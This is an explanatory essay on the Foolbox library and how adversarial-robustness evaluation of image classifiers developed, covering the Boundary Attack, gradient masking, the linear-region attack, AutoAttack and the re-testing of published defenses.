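# Jonas Rauber's Foolbox and what it showed about testing adversarial defenses

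## What did Foolbox measure, and why was a common toolbox needed?

Foolbox is an open-source Python library for testing how easily small, deliberate changes to an input can cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released it in 2017 at the University of Tübingen. It is usually used to test image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

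An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, and the change is called a perturbation. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe a typical case in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. VGG-19, a standard image-recognition network, may correctly label a photograph "tiger cat", but shifting the pixel values slightly in a particular direction changes its answer to "bus". People often cannot see the difference between the two pictures. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such perturbations.

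Most of the field uses three norms to measure the size of a perturbation. L0 counts the changed pixels, L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attack changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4. The perturbation has an L0 size of 2, an L-infinity size of 0.4 and an L2 size of 0.5. A model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to just five, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated norm.

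The norm is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, sort these assumptions into goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The permitted perturbation usually has a maximum size, written epsilon. The attacker may know every parameter of the network or see only the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on perturbation size match real threats poorly, but such limits make a claim of robustness precise enough to refute.

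Rauber did this work as a doctoral researcher in Bethge's laboratory. Foolbox is the part most clearly his own. He is first author of the 2017 paper, which notes that he and Brendel contributed equally, and 1,024 of the 1,437 code changes counted in Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* record for the project came from his two accounts. He shares first authorship of two papers on attacks. One is the paper with the tiger cat, which introduced the Boundary Attack, a method that needs only the model's final answer. The other is Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. He is also named second, after Lukas Schott, on a 2019 paper about a defense for handwritten digits. He is fifth of nine authors on the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, which list people by how much they contributed to the text.

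### The smallest change that fools a model

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, adopted a definition of robustness from earlier work by Christian Szegedy and others. For an input x, let ρ(x) be the size of its minimum perturbation:

ρ(x) = the smallest d(x, x + δ) for which x + δ is adversarial

Here δ is the perturbation and d is the chosen distance. The model's robustness R is the average of ρ(x) over many inputs. The higher R is, the more an attacker must change a typical image before the model misclassifies it.

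Many papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation up to epsilon. If the minimum perturbation ρ(x) is known for every image, one can calculate robust accuracy at any epsilon by counting the images whose ρ(x) is larger than epsilon, but robust accuracy at a single epsilon is not enough to work out ρ(x) for each image.

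Nobody can compute ρ(x) exactly for a large network in practice. Croce and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Random trials do not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers therefore rely on attacks, which deliberately search for failures.

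An attack that succeeds at distance 3 proves that the minimum perturbation, ρ(x), is at most 3, but a smaller one may exist. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on ρ(x), and any error makes the model look more robust than it is. This can happen when the attack stops too early, has a badly chosen setting, or meets gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the attack but adversarial examples still exist. Formal certificates give lower bounds, distances below which no attack can succeed, but in 2019 Croce and colleagues still found them hard to obtain for medium-sized networks.

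Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | Robust accuracy at epsilon 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.67 | 67% |
| Attack B | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.33 | 67% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.67 | 33% |

At epsilon 1.5, attack A fools the model only on the first of the three images, and attack B only on the second. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 67%, which is what a tester would report after choosing B as the better attack overall. But the model can be fooled on both images, so its robust accuracy is at most 33%. It could be lower still, since a third attack might fool the model on the third image.

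### Two obstacles and a common design

Rauber and colleagues described two obstacles to this plan in 2017. Most published attacks had either no code or code for only one framework, the software used to build networks (such as TensorFlow or PyTorch). Implementations of the same attack also often differed in detail, so two papers could report results for the same attack that weren't comparable. An earlier library, CleverHans, had collected attacks but focused on TensorFlow.

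Foolbox split a test into five parts so that a user could replace one without changing the others. The model part wraps a network from any of six frameworks and lets every attack compute two things in the same way: the prediction for an input, and the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the input raises the model's loss (its error score) fastest. The criterion defines what counts as success, which can be any wrong class, one chosen class, the absence of the right class from the model's top k guesses, or a probability threshold.

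The 2017 paper describes four distance measures in Foolbox: mean squared distance, mean absolute distance, L-infinity and L0. All four rescale the pixel values first, so an image gives the same result whether its pixels are stored as 0 to 255 or 0 to 1. Mean squared distance is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixels, so it ranks perturbations of the same image in the same order as L2, though the values differ.

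The attack part included more than 15 algorithms, some using gradients, some using the model's probabilities and some using only its final decision. The last part, the adversarial object, recorded the best perturbation found so far, along with the original image, its label, the model, the criterion and the distance. A user could pass this record to an attack instead of the image alone, for instance to resume a long run after a pause.

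Foolbox also searches for attack settings automatically. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, computes the gradient g once, at the original image x, keeps only the sign of g for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same amount: x + ε · sign(g). With a fixed step size ε, the tester learns only whether that one step fooled the model. The Foolbox version looks for the smallest ε that works, so it measures a distance, and the result doesn't depend on the user choosing a good step size. The search still runs along a single line, so it misses any closer adversarial example in another direction. For attacks with several settings, Foolbox tuned only some of them, to save computation.

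Foolbox also includes a composite model, which takes its predictions from one network and its gradients from another. This helps when testing, for example, a defense that rounds pixel values before classifying them. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. A tester can instead take gradients from a similar network without the rounding step and use the defended model's predictions to check whether the result is adversarial. The composite model also works for transfer attacks, in which an attacker without access to the target's gradients uses those of a substitute.

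People can run the same code differently and get results that aren't comparable, so Rauber and colleagues asked users to report six things with every result: the Foolbox version, the input samples, the attacks, any setting changed from its default, the criterion and the distance. Under their numbering scheme, the last number in a version such as 1.2.3 would change only for fixes that did not affect benchmark results, and the middle number would change whenever results might be affected. Robustness results would then be comparable if they came from Foolbox versions with the same first two numbers.

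The project did not always keep to this. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* show that version 3.3.3 fixed an attack called AdamPGD, which had not been using Adam, the update rule it is named after. Such a fix can change results, but only the last part of the version number changed. Version 3.3.1 also included a "serious" fix to another attack, so readers need the full version number for these releases.

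### The 2020 rewrite

Working with every framework made the first Foolbox slower. It passed its data through NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays that runs on a computer's main processor, while neural networks usually run on graphics processors. Foolbox therefore had to move data back and forth between the two, and it did much of an attack's own arithmetic on the slower main processor.

*EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) removed that detour with a thin translation layer. It keeps a reference to the framework's own array and passes each operation on to the framework, so the data stay where they are. A programmer writes x.square().sum().sqrt() for the L2 norm, and the same line runs in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Gradients took more work because the three frameworks have quite different interfaces for computing them. EagerPy uses JAX's style for all three, in which the programmer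 supplies a function and gets back its value and gradient.

Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built on this base in *Foolbox Native*, rewriting every attack from scratch with one codebase for the three frameworks. All attacks could now process images in batches, as almost all had been able to do since version 2.0.0. The 2020 paper gives no timings, but the *Foolbox* page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, describes version 3 as "much faster" than versions 1 and 2 and refers to a comparison stored with the code.

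Development has since almost stopped. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed 29 open issues and no code changes over the previous year, although it logged an upload in December 2025. The newest release on PyPI, 3.3.4, was more than two years old. The project tests against PyTorch 1.10.1 and similarly old versions of the other frameworks. Its maintainers expect newer versions to work, but a user today would need to check. People still install Foolbox, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 13,827 downloads from PyPI in a month.

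### Does the same attack give the same result?

Once several libraries were in use, researchers could measure the second obstacle of 2017. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks against nine image classifiers. The implementations came from six libraries, including Foolbox, and from the attacks' inventors. With few exceptions, each kept its default settings. Each could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients) together.

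They again compare against the minimum for each image, the smallest distance that any implementation found, and plot the resulting robust accuracy against epsilon. An implementation scores 100% if its own curve coincides with this combined curve, and less as the area between the two grows. In the three-image example, the combined curve reaches zero at epsilon 2.8. Up to that point, the area under it is 1.67, compared with 2.20 for attack A and 2.27 for attack B. The score is (2.8 − area under the attack's curve) / (2.8 − area under the combined curve), which gives A 53% and B 47%.

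The differences between implementations of the same attack were large. APGD is a gradient attack that takes many small steps and adjusts their length. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and with the L1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes), it scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the library ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller perturbations. The gap would presumably shrink with more passes, so it reflects the default setting and the limit on passes more than a mistake in the code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) credits the 90.9% to a third library, AdvLib, but the scores for single models in the 2024 paper fit the original code and put AdvLib at about 81%.

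The inventors' code isn't always the safer choice either. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% in L2, while the original scored 36.2%. The two use different loss functions by default.

Foolbox's attacks had mixed results. Its version of DDN, an L2 attack, tied for first place on both image sets. Its version of the Brendel-Bethge attack was among the worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 30.9% in L2. This is odd because *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the attack, found it stronger than its rivals in almost every test. The pass counts suggest that Foolbox's version often failed to start. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it never used a gradient, and it reported success on 5.4% of images. Judged by that run alone, the undefended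 network would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 95% at any epsilon.

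## How did attacks that see only a model's decisions reveal overstated robustness?

Even a correctly coded attack can fail if the model masks its gradients. A clear case came up in early 2017, after Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli proposed protecting networks by saturating their units. A sigmoid unit turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it is saturated when that value is very close to 0 or 1. A penalty during training pushed the units toward saturation, and gradient-based attacks then seemed to fail. *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017), which Rauber did not co-author, rebuilt the defense in a three-layer network. The saturated network classified 97.2% of unaltered images correctly, and 96.6% after the one-step fast gradient sign method was applied. The same attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy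 to 2.5%.

Rounding made the attack fail on most images. A sigmoid with output s has slope s(1 − s), so when the computer rounds s to 1, the slope becomes exactly 0. In the saturated network, over 98% of the gradient's entries were zero, and for 97.9% of the images all of them were, so the attack left those images unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids slightly less steep, which hardly alters the output of a saturated unit but makes the gradient large enough to compute. They used this modified network to find perturbations and tried them on the saturated one, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be certain the original networks would fail in the same way.

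*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. One is that an attack without access to the gradient does better than an attack with it. An attacker who has the gradient can ignore it, so having it should never make an attack weaker. When it does, the gradient-based attack must have failed. They cautioned that the signs do not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticized this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Checks for masking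 are still used, for instance in the automated testing tool that *Auto-ART* (2026) describes.

### The Boundary Attack

To look for this sign, a tester needs a strong attack that works without gradients. The Boundary Attack is one. It is decision-based, which means that the model's final answer is all it sees. Most attacks start at the original image and search outwards for a mistake. The Boundary Attack starts from a mistake and works its way back:

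1. Find any image that the model classifies wrongly. Random pixel values will usually do. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, the starting point is a real picture from that class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
3. Take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Ask the model for its answer. If the answer is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise return to the previous one.
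5. Adjust the size of both steps and repeat.

The attack adjusts its step sizes to the shape of the boundary between right and wrong answers. Up close, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of small sideways steps should end on the wrong-answer side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. If about half or more do, it lengthens them. The attack also adjusts the step towards the original according to how often that step succeeds, and the search ends when the step has shrunk almost to zero.

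The Boundary Attack needs a very large number of queries. On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image and no backward passes. The gradient-based attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of the strongest of the time, took 16,000 of each. DeepFool, a fast gradient attack that treats the network as linear at every step, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier.

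The Boundary Attack found the smallest typical perturbation on only one of five undefended models, though its perturbations were never much larger than those of the best gradient attack. It also fooled two commercial Clarifai services, which recognize brands and celebrities, using only the name each service returned. Those models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures contained slightly visible noise.

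The attack is more useful on a model with masked gradients, and Brendel and colleagues demonstrated this on defensive distillation. This defense trains one network on the output probabilities of another. During training, both networks divide their raw class scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At test time the temperature goes back to 1, so the scores are much larger and the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient of the usual loss then vanishes, much as in the saturated network. In its first tests, the defense reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

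The table gives the median squared distance per pixel that each attack needed. MNIST is a set of small gray pictures of handwritten digits.

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0.042 | fails | 0.000025 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

Brendel and colleagues called the perturbations for standard and distilled networks "fairly similar" in size. That is fair for MNIST, where the distance itself (the square root of these figures) rose by 8%, but on CIFAR-10 it rose by about half. With only one network of each kind, it is hard to know whether distillation caused the increase or whether any retrained network might have differed as much. The distilled network's perturbation on CIFAR-10 still changed a typical pixel by less than one of the 256 brightness levels, so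 the defense had clearly failed. Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in 2016 by applying gradient attacks to the raw scores instead of the probabilities. To do so, they had to work out where the gradient was disappearing, which the Boundary Attack did not require.

### A model that was robust in one norm

The attack's most informative result concerned a defense that had withstood earlier attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples generated as it learns. They generated the examples with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. They trained their MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and it kept 89.3%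 accuracy under their strongest attack of that size. They also reported "quite good accuracy" against L2 perturbations as large as 4.5.

Joint first authors Schott and Rauber and their colleagues tested both statements in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019. The L-infinity result held up, with 88% accuracy at 0.3 under all their attacks combined, close to the 88.79% that other researchers had measured. The L2 result did not hold up. The next table shows accuracy under perturbations up to an L2 distance of 1.5.

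| Attack | What it uses | Undefended network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | gradients | 18% | 91% |
| Iterative gradient attack | gradients | 13% | 88% |
| Boundary Attack | decisions | 21% | 37% |
| All L2 attacks, best per image | | 8% | 35% |

Both gradient attacks beat the Boundary Attack on the undefended network, but the Boundary Attack beats both by a wide margin on the adversarially trained one. This is the warning sign that Athalye and colleagues described.

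The network's 35% accuracy in L2 is consistent with its 89% in L-infinity, so it does not show that the defense was broken. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 forbids a large change to any pixel, but an L2 limit of 1.5 lets an attacker turn two pixels from black to white, since √2 is about 1.41. The network had never trained against such changes. Mądry and colleagues had overstated their secondary claim, which was about L2. Their plot put the median L2 perturbation above 5, while the Boundary Attack brought it down to 1.4. The undefended network's median was 1.1, so adversarial training had added very little robustness in this norm. In L0 it seems to have done harm. When the attacker could change up to 12 pixels, accuracy was 0%, compared with 19% for the undefended network.

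The MNIST images help explain why gradient-based attacks overstated robustness. Almost every pixel is black or white. If a network first rounds each pixel to black or white, a black pixel brightened by 0.3 becomes black again and the attack has no effect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that rounding the input of an ordinary network gives robustness similar to that of the adversarially trained model. Experiments in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) suggest that networks trained against L-infinity attacks on MNIST learn a similar threshold. A small change to a pixel below the threshold has no effect, so the gradient does not reveal that a large change to a few pixels would work.

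Athalye and colleagues had judged that this kind of adversarial training does not mask gradients after examining a CIFAR-10 network in the norm it was trained for. They also warned that L-infinity training gives only limited protection in other norms. A model's gradients may be useful to an attacker in one norm and useless in another, so a tester has to check for masking in each norm separately.

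Decision-based attacks can also overstate robustness when used alone. Schott and colleagues also tested an ordinary network with rounded inputs. At L2 distance 1.5, the Boundary Attack left it with 84% accuracy, but DeepFool left 11% once they computed its gradients as though the rounding step were absent. All attacks together left 3%. Rounding turns a smooth boundary into something like a staircase, which probably hinders the Boundary Attack because it relies on the boundary being nearly flat.

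### The defense that came with the test

Schott and colleagues also proposed a defense, called analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS trains ten generative models, each of which learns to turn a short list of numbers into a picture of one digit, whereas an ordinary classifier learns which features separate the ten digits. To classify a picture, ABS searches each model for the list that best reproduces it, trying 8,000 random lists and refining the best one with 50 gradient steps. It then chooses the digit whose model fits the picture best.

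An attacker can't compute ordinary gradients through this search, and the paper acknowledges that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. The team therefore estimated gradients numerically, by changing pixels slightly and measuring the effect on the output. They also ran decision-based attacks and designed a new one for this defense, the Latent Descent attack. It finds the most likely wrong digit, uses that digit's model to reconstruct the current picture as closely as possible, and blends 1% of the reconstruction into the picture. It repeats this until the model's decision changes, then searches back towards the original to make the perturbation smaller.

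ABS kept 80% accuracy at L2 distance 1.5 under all attacks combined, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network. The median perturbation was 2.3, and many of the altered digits looked ambiguous to people too. But at an L-infinity distance of 0.3, ABS's accuracy was only 8%. A second version with rounded pixels reached 77% in that test but only 39% in the L2 test. The paper's claim to the best robustness in all three norms therefore depends on two different models.

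The L2 figure is not certain. The Latent Descent attack, designed for ABS, left 85% accuracy, while the general-purpose Boundary Attack left 83%, so a better specialized attack may well exist. Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound on the minimum perturbation, but it averaged 0.69, far below 2.3, and holds only if the search inside ABS finds the best reconstruction. They invited others to attack the trained model. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) included ABS in a comparison, but it again used numerically estimated gradients, so it did little to settle the matter. ABS also did not carry over easily to harder images. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified just 54% of unaltered images correctly.

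### Searching one linear region at a time

Even 35% was too high for the adversarially trained network. In 2019, Croce, Rauber and Hein lowered the figure with an attack that has full access to the model but does not follow the slope of the loss.

Their attack exploits the structure of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The space of all possible images therefore divides into a huge number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the network's class scores are simple linear formulas. For an image x with original class c, the attack solves this problem in one region:

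minimize ‖δ‖₂, such that the score of some other class at x + δ is at least the score of c, x + δ lies in the region, and all pixel values are valid

This problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum without getting stuck in a poor local one. Solving it in every region would give the exact minimum perturbation, but there are far too many regions to do that. The attack starts with a training image from another class and moves along the line towards x until it reaches the boundary. Then it repeatedly picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far, solves the problem in that point's region, and keeps the result if it is closer to x. For MNIST, Croce and colleagues checked up to 500 regions from each of five starting images.

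They ran the attacks on the first 500 test images, using the same trained network as Schott and colleagues. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack at four L2 distances.

| Attack | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, one start | 92.4% | 88.6% | 81.2% | 75.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10,000 starts | 87.8% | 74.8% | 53.6% | 24.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 88.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
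| Linear-region attack | 73.6% | 25.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

At distance 2.0, gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points still measured the network's accuracy as 53.6%, when it was really at most 3.2%. More computing time does help a gradient attack against masking, but here it helped slowly. At distance 1.5, the new attack alone reduced accuracy to 25.8%, about nine points lower than the whole collection of attacks in the 2018 paper did.

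The linear-region attack's advantage was much smaller elsewhere. Against an MNIST network trained on L2 perturbations, gradient descent with 10,000 starts beat it by five points at distance 2.5. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack came slightly closer to the best result on average (0.4 points away, compared with 0.6). The linear-region attack was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 CIFAR-10 images, while Carlini and Wagner's took 55. Croce and colleagues recommended it mainly for its reliability. In the main tests, it was never more than five points from the best attack, while every rival fell at least 50 points short in some case, and Carlini and Wagner's fell more than 60 short.

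### Following the boundary with gradients

By then it was clear that a gradient could be useless near the original image but informative elsewhere. In 2019 Brendel, Rauber and three colleagues used this to build a faster attack. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from an image that the model classifies differently and moves along the boundary towards the original. But it uses the gradient to choose each step, while the Boundary Attack tries random steps.

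On the boundary between two classes, the model gives both the same probability, so the difference between their log-probabilities is zero. The gradient of that difference is at right angles to the boundary and so shows which way the boundary runs. At each step, the attack treats the boundary as flat and looks for the point on it closest to the original image, while keeping all pixel values valid and staying within a set distance of the current image. This distance limit is the main setting a user has to choose. Because the search stays on the boundary, it avoids the areas around the original image where the gradient is close to zero and other gradient attacks get stuck.

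Brendel and colleagues tested their new L2 attack on six models, with five runs per image and a wide range of settings for every attack. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, its median L2 perturbation was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.59 for DDN, a more recent gradient attack. On the distilled network, where all three attacks avoided the vanishing probabilities, the medians were almost equal at 1.07, 1.09 and 1.07. The new attack usually came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, whereas Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred. With a single run and a single setting, the new attack's results were about 15 to 19% worse, a similar loss to that of the older attacks.

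## How did advice on testing defenses lead to AutoAttack and RobustBench?

A tester who used only gradient attacks would have missed how vulnerable the adversarially trained MNIST network was to L2 perturbations. By February 2019 such mistakes were so common that Carlini and colleagues, including Rauber and Brendel, published a checklist of them. They listed an item only if they knew of several failed evaluations that it would have caught. Many items require judgment, but some are routine checks based on what any working attack must do.

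### Checks that expose a weak attack

An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and extra steps should never make it weaker. The guidelines recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first run stopped too early and overstated the model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 (eight of the 256 brightness levels), gradient attacks usually settle within 1,000 steps, though some models have needed a million. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester can't use the threat model to justify stopping early.

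A larger epsilon can't make an attack weaker, since every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2. With no limit, the success rate must reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class. In L-infinity, an epsilon of 0.5 is enough if pixel values run from 0 to 1, since the attacker can then turn every picture the same plain gray and no model can do better than guess. Checking for 100% success without a limit would have caught the faulty run of Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack, which has no distance limit and yet failed on most images.

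Carlini and colleagues also check whether a gradient-free attack does better than gradient-based ones, which Athalye and colleagues had described as a sign of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks on each image and asking what the images where the gradient-free attack does better have in common. They also suggest trying at least one decision-based attack. Such attacks are slow, but a defense has fewer ways to block them by accident.

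Running many attacks helps only if they work differently. The basic iterative method, for example, is projected gradient descent without the random first step, so a tester who runs both learns little more than from running one. With adversarial training, a model may learn to defeat the particular attack it trained on, so testing it with that attack alone is likely to overstate its robustness.

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if they have the model. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they examined as testing them. The guidelines therefore call for researchers to release their code and the exact trained network used for the published results, since a retrained one may perform differently. Foolbox's reporting rules had covered test settings but not whether to release the model.

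Carlini and colleagues warned that the checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expected some useless defenses to pass every item, and they noted that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not.

### From a checklist to a fixed test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called the guidelines "seminal" but found that even researchers who tried to follow them could misjudge robustness. They thought this was because testers had to retune their attacks for every new defense, so they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose.

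This goes against part of the earlier advice from Carlini and colleagues, who had written that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough because those defaults suit existing defenses. Croce and Hein did not dispute this. They offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, and researchers can still add their own attacks.

AutoAttack has modest links to Rauber's work. Croce and Hein had written the linear-region paper with him. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, FAB, comes from a separate paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). That paper cites the linear-region paper and the Boundary Attack, and it compares FAB with other attacks, including the linear-region attack and Foolbox's version of DeepFool. Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five L2 distances, robust accuracy was 37.0%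 under the linear-region attack, 35.6% under FAB and 44.9% under projected gradient descent. Croce and Hein name DeepFool as the attack most closely related to FAB, and Rauber is not an author of the FAB paper or the 2020 AutoAttack paper.

### The four attacks

Two of the attacks in AutoAttack are versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The first step size is twice epsilon, enough to cross the whole permitted range. APGD checks its progress at set points, starting after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. In Croce and Hein's tests with the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of projected gradient descent on 32 of 43 models. It lost mainly on models with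 masked gradients, where a very large fixed step worked best.

The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. As with defensive distillation, its gradient vanishes if the model's raw class scores are very large, and a model can multiply its scores by any positive number without changing its answers. The other version uses a loss designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw scores:

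DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. The loss is positive only when the model makes a mistake. If a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss either, because the formula contains only differences. The cross-entropy attack works much worse after the multiplication, because the probability of the correct class rises from 0.87 to a value that a computer rounds to 1.

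AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time. It replaces z_other with the score of the target class, and z₃ with the average of the third and fourth scores. Without the second change, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was in third place. The attack tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

FAB searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation instead of any within epsilon. At each step it treats the network as linear, which makes the boundary with another class flat. It finds the point on this boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. DeepFool uses only the first point, so it tends to end up further from the original than necessary. After crossing the boundary, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original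 and continues. It has no step size, and one run gives the robust accuracy for every epsilon.

Rescaling does not affect FAB either, because FAB uses only the position of the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, projected gradient descent with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a million and chose a better step size, the same attack left 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without any adjustment.

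The fourth member, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses random search instead of gradients. For L-infinity, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting the colors in each up or down by epsilon. It then picks a square at random, shifts the colors inside it up or down by epsilon, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

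AutoAttack probably uses Square Attack rather than the Boundary Attack because it is faster. Square Attack requires the model's scores, which show whether a failed change brought the model closer to a mistake, while the Boundary Attack uses only the model's decisions, which show only whether an attack has already succeeded. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image, far fewer than the Boundary Attack used, though the Boundary Attack had the harder task of making the perturbation as small as possible. However, a defense that hides or rounds its scores can stop Square Attack without stopping a decision-based attack.

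Croce and Hein kept all of AutoAttack's settings the same for every dataset and norm, with 100 steps for each run of its three gradient-based attacks. A researcher therefore can't make a defense look better, by accident or on purpose, by choosing a poor step size or too few steps. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds.

### Fifty-eight models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give the same answer every time. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. It was 0.03 points higher for the other model, whose developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. All nine scored lower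 than published, seven by more than 10 points.

Small differences from the published figures mean little, because some of those figures came from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the models themselves. Neither problem explains a drop of 30 points. Some researchers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out their defenses.

The next table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity distance of about 8/255. The first is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The second, also used in the rescaling example, was trained with a new loss in place of cross-entropy. The third was trained with a constraint on its gradients, and the fourth, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer.

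| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| New loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Constrained gradients | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

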